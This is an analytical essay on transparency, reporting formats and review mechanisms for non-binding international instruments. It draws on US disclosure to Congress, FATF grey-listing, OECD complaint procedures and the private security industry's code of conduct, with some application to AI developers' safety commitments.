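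Between October 2023 and March 2025 the State Department reported 311 texts to Congress. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, puts the number of non-binding ones at 88. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared the two kinds in GAO's *International Commitments* (2026):

| | Binding agreements | Non-binding instruments |
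|---|---|---|
| Reported late to Congress | 30% | 25% |
| Published, where the law required it (estimate) | 77% | 100% |
| Published within 120 days (estimate) | 38% | 78% |

The department did better with the non-binding texts, though the auditors could only check instruments that agencies had identified and handed over.

The disclosures include some major policies. The State Department's *Information described in 1 USC 112b(a)(1)(A)(iii) and (B)(iii)* (2026) lists twelve instruments that the department reported on 30 January 2026. Five concern the transfer of migrants to countries other than their own, including Palau and Dominica, and five concern health cooperation with African countries. The Congressional Research Service also mentions a memorandum with Iran from June 2026 and a political understanding among several states on the military use of AI. An arrangement with El Salvador on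 detaining people removed from the United States reached Congress after the senior opposition member of the Senate committee requested it in writing. This is a good reason to let the opposition trigger disclosure, since a government may not volunteer texts that embarrass it.

The system has deteriorated since the auditors' period ended. Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, sued the State Department in March 2026. Anderson (2026), a Lawfare editor, gives the plaintiff's side in *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*, describing months without any new texts on the department's website, followed by sporadic and late additions. On 31 August, the federal judge in *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026) allowed most of the case to proceed, but did not decide whether the department had broken the law. The judge held that being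 denied a text the Act makes public is enough of an injury to sue over. A publisher may therefore be able to sue for the text of a non-binding promise, even though nobody can sue the United States under international law for breaking it.

### British practice

In Britain, the Foreign Office has treaties published, laid before Parliament, registered with the UN and eventually sent to the National Archives, according to the UK government's *UK Treaties*. Under a 2010 act, Parliament has 21 sitting days to object before the government ratifies a treaty. None of this applies to memoranda of understanding that are not legally binding. The government decides case by case whether to publish them, and has published some, such as one with Qatar on cooperation in conflict resolution.

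In 1924 Arthur Ponsonby, a junior Foreign Office minister, promised to lay treaties before Parliament and to inform it of other commitments and understandings. Members of the House of Lords have argued that this promise covers non-binding arrangements. In a letter read out in the Lords in May 2022, the government denied that there had ever been a convention of routinely publishing such arrangements, according to Hansard (2022), the official record of debates.

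The disagreement had practical consequences. A month earlier Britain had signed a memorandum with Rwanda to send asylum seekers there. The government published the text, but publication alone did not satisfy the Lords International Agreements Committee, because ministers had already settled the policy. In UK Parliament's *Significant concerns about UK Rwanda asylum arrangement expressed by Lords committee* (2022), the committee objected that Parliament had not scrutinised the memorandum and that nobody could enforce its safeguards in law. The government later replaced it with a treaty.

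The House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee asked for a public register of all non-binding instruments. The government refused in 2024, calling the idea "impractical" and of little value, according to Wired-Gov, which republishes official announcements. When asked in May 2026 for a list of the instruments concluded since July 2024, a minister replied in the FCDO's *Treaties* (2026) that the Foreign Office keeps no central list and that any department can negotiate such instruments. The responsible department may tell Parliament about instruments of public importance.

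The American figures cast some doubt on the claim that a register is impractical. The whole federal government reported 88 instruments over 18 months, or about five a month. A British register limited to significant texts might well be of similar size, although the American figure leaves out most military and intelligence arrangements. A register also makes omissions visible. American auditors could measure delays because they had a list and a deadline. In Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026), the incoming chair of the Lords International Agreements Committee is still asking how many non-binding agreements Britain has and what they cover.

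### Why reports need a common format

Knowing what a text says and who has joined it does not reveal whether they follow it. Suppose two AI companies have promised to test their models for serious risks before release and to fix what they find. At the end of the year, company A reports that it fixed 95 per cent of the serious problems its tests uncovered. Company B reports that it tested every model before release. Both statements are true, and both sound reassuring, but a reader cannot compare them, because each company has chosen its most flattering figure. A common template would make both fill in the same rows:

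| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Models released | 10 | 4 |
| Models tested before release | 2 | 4 |
| Serious problems found | 20 | 50 |
| Serious problems fixed before release | 19 | 40 |

Company A tested only a fifth of its models and did not say so in its report. Company B fixed 80 per cent of the problems it found and released its models with the other ten unresolved. The table shows what to ask each company next, but not which company is safer. B may have more problems than A or may have looked harder, and nobody knows what problems A's eight untested models have.

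The numbers are comparable only if the template also defines its terms. If company A counts a problem as serious only when it could cost lives, while company B also counts leaked passwords, B will look worse because its definition is stricter. The template should also fix the reporting period and define what counts as a test. Otherwise companies will answer the same questions, as they do in the OECD's reporting framework for AI developers, but their answers won't be comparable.

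People also tend to leave out information that a form has no space for. The State Department's rules require agencies to describe the legal authority for each non-binding instrument, but the form it sends them has no field for this. GAO found that the department gave Congress the same general statement about the president's constitutional powers for all the non-binding instruments it reported.

The department also tells agencies to reply only if they have an instrument to report, so it cannot distinguish an agency that concluded none from one that forgot to reply. GAO recommended asking each agency to confirm that it had nothing to submit, but the department declined. For the same reason, a template for companies should require them to write "none" or "not tested" rather than leave a blank.

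### What can stay confidential

As Palosaari observed, negotiators may find it easier to give up a bad position behind closed doors. This is a reason not to publish who said what, but outsiders can comment on a draft without knowing that. The American disclosure rules allow this confidentiality during negotiations because they apply only once an instrument is final. Delaying publication can also help. For example, the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting but full transcripts only after about five years.

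Some safety information is dangerous to publish. If a developer finds that its model can help someone make a pathogen, publishing the test questions and the model's answers would give readers the same help. Software security flaws pose a similar problem, so researchers usually report them to the manufacturer privately and publish the details after a repair is available, or after a fixed period such as 90 days. An AI developer can disclose that it tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, who ran the tests, how serious the results were and what safeguards it added, while withholding details that would help an attacker.

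Secrecy is much easier to accept if someone independent can see the material. Under the American rules, classified instruments stay off the public website but still go to Congress in a classified annex. The exemption for military and intelligence instruments is harder to defend. It depends on which agency's authority an instrument rests on, not on whether its content is sensitive, so even a harmless text can be kept from both Congress and the public.

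| | Should be public | Can be withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Main drafts, comments, reasons for important changes | Records of negotiating sessions, fallback positions |
| Instrument | Full text with side letters, adherents, dates of joining and leaving | At most a sensitive annex, if its existence is public and an independent body can read it |
| Conduct | Results for each commitment, including failures, and an outline of the method | Details that would help an attacker, genuine trade secrets, the identity of whistleblowers |

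Whoever withholds something should say so and give the reason. Otherwise a reader cannot distinguish a dangerous result from a test that nobody ran.

### When disclosure replaces action

A more serious objection is that publication can replace action. Under California's AI law, for instance, a developer can drop an inconvenient safety commitment as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A company could also report the same failure every year and still satisfy a reporting requirement. Governments may find disclosure rules convenient because they meet less resistance than rules that require companies to change.

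Supporters of disclosure have acknowledged its limits. According to the Congressional Record (2022), the Senate committee behind the 2022 amendment called the Act "only the starting point" and said it did not replace consultation with Congress. In the British debate of March 2026, Lord German complained that the government was offering information about non-binding instruments when Parliament wanted to scrutinize them. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that telling Congress about an arrangement is not the same as obtaining its consent.

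This is a good reason to do more than disclose, but it doesn't justify disclosing less, since a failure that nobody knows about is even less likely to lead to action. Publication achieves more when someone who reads the reports has the power to respond. The Moscow dissidents had the authoritative text of the Helsinki Final Act and collected evidence that their government was violating it, but the Soviet authorities arrested the group's founder, Yuri Orlov, in February 1977.

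## Review: who checks conduct and who can change the text

The Moscow dissidents could document what their government did, but the Helsinki Final Act gave them nobody to complain to. Review fills this gap. It consists of four activities, and an instrument can have some of them without the others:

- Monitoring: someone other than the adherent regularly checks its conduct.
- Complaints: outsiders can ask someone to investigate a suspected breach.
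- Consequences: an adherent that fails pays a price, such as a published finding against it.
- Revision: the adherents follow a fixed procedure to correct or update the text.

Pauwelyn and colleagues' definition of accountability is useful for assessing the parts that concern conduct. They define it as a relationship between an actor that exercises public authority and a forum, which may belong to the rule-making process or be an outside stakeholder. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

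Under this definition, a company that publishes an annual report is not yet accountable, because no forum can question it or reach a verdict. Pauwelyn and colleagues treat transparency as a precondition for accountability, not a form of it. The definition doesn't require a court or a fine, only that the actor could face some consequence. They wrote the definition for public authority, and it fits company promises best once those promises have started to function as rules for others.

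### Money laundering and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries and several others set up in 1989, runs one of the strictest review systems for any non-binding text. Its Recommendations set out how governments should fight money laundering and terrorist financing, for example by making banks identify their customers. A country must put the Recommendations into binding domestic law before it can become a full member.

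Experts from other governments study each country's laws, visit, interview officials and banks, and rate both the laws and how well they work in practice. A country that does badly gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress, a regional group of reviewers drafts an action plan in consultation with it, according to FATF (2025). The government then makes a high-level political commitment to complete the plan by a deadline, and the FATF adds the country to its public "grey list". The country reports regularly until it has finished the plan. Reviewers then visit to confirm that the reforms will last, and the FATF's members decide by consensus whether to remove the country from the list.

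Bulgaria went through this whole process. FATF's *grey list* (2026) records that it made its commitment in October 2023. By June 2026 it had, among other things, cleaned up its register of who really owns companies and improved its investigations of high-level corruption, so the members approved a visit. They removed Bulgaria from the list on 30 October 2026, three years after it joined. Haiti has been on the list since June 2021, and all its deadlines have expired.

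The grey list had 22 jurisdictions in June 2026, according to the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports four removals in October and no additions, which leaves 18. A separate "black list" contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar.

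The FATF does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries, and it objects to banks cutting off whole classes of customers. Banks often react to a listing anyway, because doing business with a listed country may get them into trouble with their own regulators.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found a large and statistically significant fall in capital inflows when the FATF gray-listed a country. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated what flows into listed countries would have been without the listing, and put the loss at 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also compared inflows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, which helps to separate the effect of the listing from that of the weaknesses that led to it, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries that left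 the list recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

However, Lagarda and Verastegui review older studies that found little or no consistent effect, including one of 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007. They blame the use of annual data, which blur what happens around the date of a listing. A study using monthly data on payment messages between banks found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments. On balance, the newer and more detailed data suggest that grey-listing does cause harm.

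Lagarda and Verastegui are careful not to claim that the FATF's listing process reduces money laundering, though the FATF considers its lists effective. According to FATF's *"Black and grey" lists*, it had publicly identified 112 jurisdictions by October 2024, of which 85 had since made the necessary reforms and left the process. This is good evidence that governments change their laws and procedures under pressure, but weaker evidence that criminals launder less money, since a government can pass a law, open more investigations and satisfy its reviewers while criminals move the money by another route.

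### Effective but disputed

The FATF does very well at holding governments accountable for following its Recommendations. Governments must explain their conduct to a forum that judges it, and a bad judgment costs them money. The FATF itself is less accountable to others.

None of the 18 jurisdictions now on the FATF's grey list is a full member in its own right. Most poorer countries take part only through the regional bodies, and U4's *The participation of low and middle-income countries* cites criticism that the FATF does not make clear how much influence this gives them. In *Legitimacy of power exercised by FATF under international law*, Otudor and Bagheri (2023) call for open membership because the present arrangement looks discriminatory. In *Do Things Fall Apart?*, Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024) complain that researchers have paid little attention to the politics and biases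 of listing.

This has affected Africa most. The Commonwealth Lawyers Association reports that 22 of Africa's 54 states went on the grey list after the fourth round of evaluations. Early in 2024, sub-Saharan countries made up 12 of the 21 listed jurisdictions, although RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing* argues that many of them posed little threat to the international financial system.

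These numbers do not prove bias, because poor countries often have weak financial supervision and the FATF has also listed some of its own members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. But a country can have weak supervision without endangering others, as the FATF has partly conceded. In October 2024 it changed its criteria to focus on its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial-sector assets above $10 billion. The least developed countries now face active review only if the FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk, and they may get two years to improve first. FATF (2024) expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list in the new round of evaluations.

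Only four African countries remain on the list (Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan). The countries that left did so by completing their action plans. The new criteria explain little of the decline so far, because they apply only to the round that has just begun.

The reform probably made the system fairer, but the members decided on it and could reverse it. A government outside the FATF can improve its own rating, but it has no vote on what the reviewers look for and cannot appeal against how foreign banks react. The lack of a vote is more serious because strong review has made the Recommendations hard to ignore.

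### Complaints against companies

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises have a different kind of review, which starts with a complaint. Each of the 52 adhering governments must set up a National Contact Point to handle complaints about companies operating in or from its territory, even though the companies themselves have not promised anything.

The Guidelines date from 1976 and the contact points from 1984, but the complaints procedure was added only in 2000. Complaints can come from any country. The contact point first decides whether the issues deserve further examination. If it accepts the case, it offers to help both sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation. It then publishes a final statement, which may include recommendations and, in some countries, a "determination" of whether the company followed the Guidelines. Afterwards it should check what the company has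 done.

For example, on 6 April 2021 the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers (IAATW), a trade union body, complained about Uber to the Dutch contact point. It alleged that Uber had failed to look properly into risks to its drivers' health, safety, earnings and hours, and into how it blocked drivers from the app. The complaint concerned seven countries, including India and Nigeria, whose governments do not adhere to the Guidelines. OECD's *International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers (IAATW) & Uber Technologies, Inc. (Uber)* lists the contact points of Costa Rica, Britain and the United States as supporting the Dutch one.

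The Dutch office published its initial assessment in June 2022. Mediation never started, because the union and the company could not agree on its terms. The office therefore examined the issues itself and published a final statement on 21 May 2025, more than four years after the complaint. It found that Uber had not met the Guidelines in three respects:

- Uber had not done enough about the risk that drivers earned less than a living wage.
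- Its practices for deactivating drivers fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and the handling of grievances, which mattered all the more because algorithms were involved in the decisions.
- It had not sufficiently involved drivers and their representatives in decisions that affected them.

The office recommended, among other things, that Uber work towards a living wage, and planned to check progress a year later, but it could not order the company to pay anyone. The union still found the statement useful. IAATW (2025) called for a year of united labour action and wanted to use the findings as material for a binding ILO convention.

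### What the complaints achieve

The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) reports that the contact points received 120 new complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record of 58 in 2020. Individuals submitted 71 per cent of the 2025 complaints. The contact points closed 56 cases during 2025, rejecting 26 at the initial assessment and concluding 30 after accepting them. Seven of the 30 ended in an agreement.

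The report also contains a lower-sounding and a higher-sounding figure, and it is easy to confuse them. An agreement followed in 25 per cent of the cases that went to mediation, but only 40 per cent of accepted cases got that far. Recommendations were much more common, and appeared in 83 per cent of final statements. Earlier figures, some of them from OECD's *Increasing impact, addressing challenges*, show how much the results vary:

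| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases accepted | 66% | 58% | 54% |
| Mediated cases that led to agreement | 73% | 57% | 25% |
| Cases without agreement in which the company refused mediation | 64% | 59% | 39% |
| Average duration | 962 days | 1,067 days | 883 days |

A few difficult disputes could account for the fall in the agreement rate, because only about a dozen cases are mediated each year. More companies also took part in mediation in 2025, possibly including some that were less willing to settle. The lower acceptance rate has a simpler explanation. Individuals often complain about matters outside the Guidelines or cannot support their claims, and contact points accepted only 39 per cent of their cases, compared with 86 per cent of those from NGOs.

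The delays are a more serious problem. Even after the improvement in 2025, the average case took about 29 months, compared with the recommended 12 to 14. OECD's *Dutch NCP is trusted and effective* (2026) reports frequent delays at the Dutch office, one of the better regarded, because its cases are numerous and increasingly complex. A driver who lost access to the app in 2021 probably did not wait for the final statement.

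Follow-up is weaker still. Sixteen of the cases that ended in 2024 had plans for follow-up, but in 2025 the contact points reported following up on recommendations in only six. The company had carried out all the recommendations in two of these and none in another two. In the remaining two, the contact point recorded both sides' views without reaching a conclusion.

The effects of a review can take years to appear. In January 2022 the British contact point found that Bonsucro, an organisation that certifies sugar, had readmitted a Thai company without properly examining alleged human rights violations in Cambodia. The parties had failed to agree during the procedure, but they resumed talks in January 2025, after the contact point got in touch again, and reached an agreement outside its procedure. Nobody can say whether they would have done so without the finding against Bonsucro, but the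 finding is unlikely to have weakened the complainants' position.

The Guidelines cover companies whether or not those companies have endorsed them, so people can also use the procedure to complain about AI developers. In 2025, 13 of the complaints concerned the information and communication sector, in which the OECD includes AI companies. The OECD adopted guidance on responsible AI in 2026 and expects it may change what contact points have to deal with.

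### Changing the text

Checking conduct against a rule does little good if the rule is outdated. Pauwelyn and colleagues quote the legal scholar Nico Krisch, who calls the ability to revise norms a key democratic demand. They point out that treaties are often hard to revise because an amendment may need every party's agreement and new parliamentary votes. The FATF revised its Recommendations three times between 1990 and 2014.

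ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years. Its member national standards bodies vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard, and report whether anyone in their country uses it. The vote takes place even if nobody has complained, so a standard cannot stay in place merely because everyone has forgotten it. Separate certification bodies, not ISO, check whether companies follow the standards, for instance when customers demand a certificate.

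The OECD sets a similar deadline in its Recommendations, non-binding texts that its Council adopts. The Council typically instructs a committee to report on how governments have implemented the text, how widely they have publicized it and whether it is still relevant. The first report usually comes after about five years.

Governments adopted the OECD AI Principles, for example, in May 2019 as a Recommendation that required a report within five years. It contains principles for those who develop and use AI, and advice for national policy. By the time of the report, chatbots and image generators had spread around the world, and the report led to a revised text in May 2024. The new version has more on false information, environmental sustainability and the responsibilities of companies throughout a system's life. It also calls for ways to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that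 risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. The OECD Council had updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023, without waiting for the full review.

The Principles have a respectable record of revision, but there is little review of whether anyone follows them. The report to the Council describes what governments are doing without grading them, and a person harmed by an AI system cannot file a complaint that someone broke the Principles. In the OECD's separate reporting framework, AI companies describe their own practices.

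A fixed procedure has an advantage over a company's freedom to rewrite its own policy because everyone knows when the review is due and who decides, and can prepare arguments before the decision instead of reading about it afterwards. It doesn't guarantee a better text, since the voters can weaken a rule as easily as strengthen it.

### Do reviewers have enough power, or too much?

Critics of peer review complain that governments go easy on each other because each reviewer will later be reviewed. Allies can also protect a country in a body that decides by consensus. In February 2018, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey reportedly held up an American-led attempt to put Pakistan on the FATF's grey list. China and Saudi Arabia soon dropped their objections, and Pakistan went on the list that June. Political protection is therefore a risk, but it did not last in this case, where the evaluation was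 public and other members cared about the outcome. Peer reviewers also know where officials tend to hide problems, while an outside auditor might have to learn this.

The contact points also review each other, which has been compulsory since 2023, but these reviews have been better at finding weaknesses than at fixing them. The OECD acknowledges that governments find it hardest to act on recommendations about the structure and resources of their contact points. In 2025, three of the 52 contact points still had no procedure for handling cases.

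Complaint bodies also lack powers, so a National Contact Point cannot make a company attend, hand over documents or compensate anyone. The *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) by OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, concludes that voluntary standards are not enough and that victims need binding regulation. OECD Watch still credits many complaints with contributing to remedies and changing business practices.

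It seems right that contact points cannot replace courts, but governments could still penalize companies for refusing to take part, without giving contact points judicial powers. Canada can withdraw trade support from companies that do not take part, and did so in 2015 after China Gold International Resources failed to respond to a complaint about a mine in Tibet. A determination also gives customers, investors and journalists more to rely on than an allegation, yet only seven contact points issued determinations in closed cases over the last three years.

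Strict review sometimes drives adherents away. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, in which governments disclose what they earn from oil, gas and mining, suspended Azerbaijan in March 2017 over restrictions on civil society, and Azerbaijan left the next day. Schemes that nobody can leave without serious consequences, such as the FATF's, do not have this problem, but companies can leave most voluntary codes whenever they like.

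A code does not always suffer when an adherent leaves. If Azerbaijan had stayed on its own terms, outsiders could have inferred less from its membership about how it treated critics, and every other member's membership would have been worth a little less. Losing members is a more serious worry for a new code that needs them before it can achieve anything. Its founders can start with light review and announce when it will become stricter. The OECD Guidelines had no complaints procedure for 24 years, which is too long to be a model, but governments did not abandon them when one was introduced. Companies would have been more tempted to leave if they had been the adherents.

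### When a check counts as review

Many companies describe an assessment by their own staff or a hired consultant as independent review. Payment alone does not make a reviewer dependent, because companies also pay the auditors of their accounts. It matters more whether the reviewer can report unfavorable findings without being penalized.

At a minimum, the adherent must not be able to choose the reviewer freely, decide what the reviewer may examine, or suppress the result. The reviewer needs a published standard and access to evidence beyond what the adherent volunteers. The reviewer must publish a conclusion even if unfavourable, and the adherent should then have to reply. Private security companies have gone further by combining outside certification with a complaints procedure.

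Suppose an AI developer hires a testing firm, gives it a week with one model, and publishes a favourable summary. Even if the testers are excellent and the summary is accurate, this is closer to self-assessment than to review, because the developer set the limits and outsiders would probably never have heard about an unfavourable result. The same week of testing would count as review, though fairly limited, if a body the developer doesn't control picked the testers and they published their findings whatever the result.

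## How an industry pledge became an accepted code: private security companies

Private security companies guard embassies, mines, ships and aid convoys, often with armed staff and in countries where the courts barely work. In 2010 some of them signed a code of conduct, but nobody outside the industry could check whether they followed it. Three years later, companies, governments and civil society groups founded an association that certifies companies against the code, hears complaints about them and can expel them. The code still creates no legal obligations of its own, but some clients, including governments, now require it of the companies they hire.

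### Governments start with their own duties

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan made armed contracting a large business, and many people believed contractors worked in a legal vacuum. In January 2006 Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, began talks with governments to correct this. The talks were still under way in September 2007, when guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad. A year later, 17 states, including the United States, Iraq and China, adopted the Montreux Document by consensus.

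The ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009) reprints the text with explanations. The first part of the text restates law that already applied to states, listed separately for the state that hires a company, the state where it works and the state where it is registered. For example, a government may not hand command of a prisoner-of-war camp to a contractor, and it is responsible for violations that private guards commit on its instructions. The second part recommends good practices for choosing, licensing and monitoring companies.

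The Montreux Document is not legally binding and creates no new obligations. States and international organisations can join by writing to the Swiss foreign ministry. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document*, 61 states and three international organisations now support it. The drafters consulted companies and civil society groups, but neither can join. A company that wanted to commit itself publicly therefore needed a different text.

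### Companies sign a code

Industry associations and companies began drafting a code of conduct for private security companies in June 2009. The Swiss government helped, and the drafters consulted the British and American governments, according to an announcement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers*. In November 2010, 58 companies signed the code in Geneva. They included Blackwater, by then renamed Xe, according to Amnesty International USA's *Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers Endorsed in Geneva*.

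The original text, in ICRC's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2010), allows guards to fire at people only in self-defence, to defend others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that threatens life. Companies must investigate every incident in which a guard uses a weapon, and must have enough money or insurance to compensate people they injure. Companies cannot use a contract with a client to excuse a breach of the code.

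Legally, this was still a corporate declaration, with many companies signing the same text. But the signatories also promised to work with governments and others to set up measurable standards and independent oversight within 18 months, including certification, field audits and a way to deal with alleged violations. Until these were in place, no company could claim certification under the code.

They missed the deadline by about 16 months, and the association held its founding meeting in Geneva on 20 September 2013. *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (Clapham, Jerbi and colleagues, 2013) reports that 708 companies had signed the code by that month. Signing had required very little of them, but joining the association meant paying fees and accepting outside checks, and most signatories did not join.

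The exact number of signatories that never joined is uncertain, because some companies joined and later left, and many current members are newcomers. The association (ICoCA) had only 98 member and affiliate companies in 2021, according to its *2021 Company Self-Assessment* (2022). Even if all 98 had been original signatories, at least 610 of the 708 were outside the association that year. Some of these had probably closed or merged, but the gap suggests that the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies will accept supervision.

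### Three groups, each with a veto

ICoCA's *Articles of Association* divide members into companies, civil society organisations and governments. Each group elects four of the twelve directors. A board decision needs eight votes, including at least two from each group, so companies and governments together cannot outvote civil society.

The same principle applies to the General Assembly. Every member has one vote, but changing the code takes two-thirds of the members present in each group. Even if every company voted to relax the rules on firearms, four governments could block the change with all ten member governments present.

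These vetoes protect the smaller groups but also make it easy to stall decisions. In April 2026, too few voting industry directors attended a board meeting, so the board could not formally adopt any resolution, even to approve its earlier minutes.

The minutes of that meeting, ICoCA's *Q1* (2026), record a membership of 189 companies and ten governments, with Belize and Panama the most recent to join. The company total includes affiliates, which have no vote and no deadline for certification but must accept reporting and monitoring. In October 2025, the membership included 60 civil society organisations and 177 companies. Of those companies, 85 were certified, 22 were "transitional" members working towards certification, and 70 were affiliates.

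### From certificate to suspension

To be certified, a company must first pass an audit by an outside certification body under a standard the board recognises, such as ISO 18788 for security operations. The company then gives the association further information about its effect on human rights and publicly declares that it will follow the code. Certification lasts three years.

A certificate mainly shows that a company has suitable policies and management systems. To find out how guards behave, the association relies on annual self-assessments, news reports, local civil society groups and visits, according to ICoCA's *Monitoring*. The executive director can order a field review unless the board objects.

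One such review took place in December 2024 at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, after UN human rights experts wrote about alleged abuses there. The reviewers spoke to guards, managers, police and local people. ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) records that they found no credible evidence implicating the certified security company. Their remit did not include investigating the police. They gave their detailed report to the security company and Barrick. The annual report summarises the review without naming the security company.

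People who say that a company has harmed them can complain to the association. The procedure has several stages:

1. The secretariat checks that the complaint alleges a specific breach of the code and harm to someone.
2. It tells the complainant about other procedures that may help, including the company's own.
3. If the complainant says that the company's procedure is unfair, inaccessible or ineffective, the secretariat reviews it.
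4. The board can then recommend corrective action within a fixed time, or offer mediation.
5. If the company does not take reasonable action or cooperate in good faith, the board must act, and may suspend or expel it.

The association cannot order compensation. Like a National Contact Point, it depends on the company's cooperation, but it can take away a membership the company may need to win contracts.

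### How buyers gave the code force

Governments that join the association undertake to promote the code in their own contracting. In August 2013, a month before the founding meeting, the US State Department said it expected to require membership for companies bidding on its next round of contracts to protect diplomats. A company that wanted this work would have to accept the association's supervision, even though no treaty or statute required it.

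According to ICoCA, Switzerland also has a law, in force since September 2015, that requires companies based there to obtain the association's certification if they provide security services abroad. The law covers only a small part of the industry. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs reports that 21 companies declared activities under it in 2025.

Private clients now also require membership in the association. All security companies working on the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, for instance, must belong to it. The secretariat told the board in April 2026 that tender requirements largely drive membership growth, especially in Iraq and Somalia, and that clients account for about 90 per cent of demand.

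Clients can also give the code legal effect by writing it into their contracts, so that a breach of the code can become a breach of contract. *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers*, by Anne-Marie Buzatu, who led the work supporting the drafting, calls this approach "a new take on binding international regulation of private actors". That description is accurate for the relationship between client and company, but a villager injured by a guard is not usually a party to the contract and may be unable to enforce it.

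### The code before and after 2013

| Test question | The 2010 text | The arrangement since 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Could those affected influence the draft? | Partly. Industry led the drafting and consulted governments and others | Largely. Civil society and governments can each block amendments, but local communities have no seats of their own |
| 2. Can others join on equal terms? | Only security companies could sign | Mostly. All three groups can join and vote, but affiliates cannot vote |
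| 3. Is there one public, authoritative text and list of adherents? | Yes. The Swiss government kept the list | Yes. The association keeps both |
| 4. Must adherents publish comparable reports? | No | No. Companies report every year on common criteria, but confidentiality rules cover the reports |
| 5. Does an outsider check conduct and hear complaints? | Not yet, only a promise to arrange it | Yes, though without power to award compensation |
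| 6. Is there a fixed procedure for revision and withdrawal? | No. The text left revision to the future association | Yes. Amendments need two-thirds of each group, and members approve the rules on withdrawal |

The improvement is greatest on questions 5 and 6. The answer to question 4 is the weakest, because a client can check whether a company is certified but cannot compare its record on the use of force with a competitor's.

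The members have used their power to revise the text. The amended version, ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021), extends the code from areas of conflict and instability to other places where security work could endanger human rights. It also covers more services, including prisons, crowd management and intelligence.

### The UN Global Compact

A UN endorsement can add much less than this. Secretary-General Kofi Annan launched the UN Global Compact in 2000, and the General Assembly has since supported it. Companies that join promise to follow ten broad principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. They must report their progress annually, and the Compact eventually removes those that do not. Its public list of participants includes a Croatian tourist board and a Brazilian credit cooperative as well as large companies.

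The Compact does not certify or inspect companies, or verify what they report. It can ask participants to respond to allegations of serious abuse, and it can remove participants. Critics call this "bluewashing", after the colour of the UN flag, because a company gains a public association with the UN without showing that it behaves any better than its competitors. The UN's own inspectors warned in 2010 that weak entry criteria and monitoring put the organisation's reputation at risk.

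John Ruggie, who helped to design the Compact before he wrote the UN Guiding Principles, defended it as a learning network in which companies would describe what they had tried, others would discuss it, and good practices would spread. He also pointed out that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to monitor companies worldwide. Strict entry rules might also have kept out the companies with the most to learn.

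This is a good defence of the Compact as a forum, but it does not justify treating membership as evidence of good conduct. A government that wants to know whether a company's guards follow firearms rules needs someone to check, and the Compact was not designed to do that.

### Weaknesses of the security code

The association can also show fewer results than its procedures might suggest. ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint* counts 48 complaints since 2015, including five in 2024. It classes ten of the complaints about members as code violations and 38 as something else, but does not make clear whether the ten were proven. In 2025, the association received nine more complaints, rejected another nine because they were not about security companies, and expelled no members. These figures do not show how many complainants obtained a remedy.

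So few complaints could mean that certified companies behave well, but it seems more likely that many victims have never heard of the association or do not trust it. Staff take complaints in English, French, Spanish, Italian and German, and may ask a civil society member to help with other languages. Arabic is not one of the five, although more member companies operate in Iraq than in any other country.

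Losing one company would hardly affect the association's finances, which weakens another objection, that it will hesitate to expel members because it relies on their fees. In 2024, companies' dues and joining fees provided about 39 per cent of its revenue. Governments provided about 54 per cent, so losing one of them might matter financially. The association spent more than it received that year, and its reserves fell by about half, to 236,313 Swiss francs. It had about ten full-time staff to oversee companies working in more than 100 countries and territories.

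The auditors are a more direct worry, because companies choose and pay their own certification bodies. The association limits the choice to bodies it has approved. There were 15 in June 2025, according to ICoCA's *Q2* (2026). This is better than letting a company hire any consultant, but a lenient auditor may still attract more customers.

Many important clients also remain outside the association. Only six of the 17 states that drafted the Montreux Document are government members, and Iraq is not one of them. The secretariat admitted in 2026 that years of efforts to recruit governments had brought limited results. Oil and mining companies can become observers, but a secretariat official told the board in April 2026 that some observers are passive. The secretariat suggested requiring clearer evidence of commitment from applicants. Directors have also worried about clients that simply hire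 the cheapest guards, which gives security companies a reason to avoid the cost of certification.

### What may not carry over

The most important advantage was that governments bought security services. They could make membership a condition of a contract without passing a law, which gave companies an immediate financial reason to accept. This pressure is weaker in an industry that sells mainly to consumers or private businesses, unless large private buyers make the same demand.

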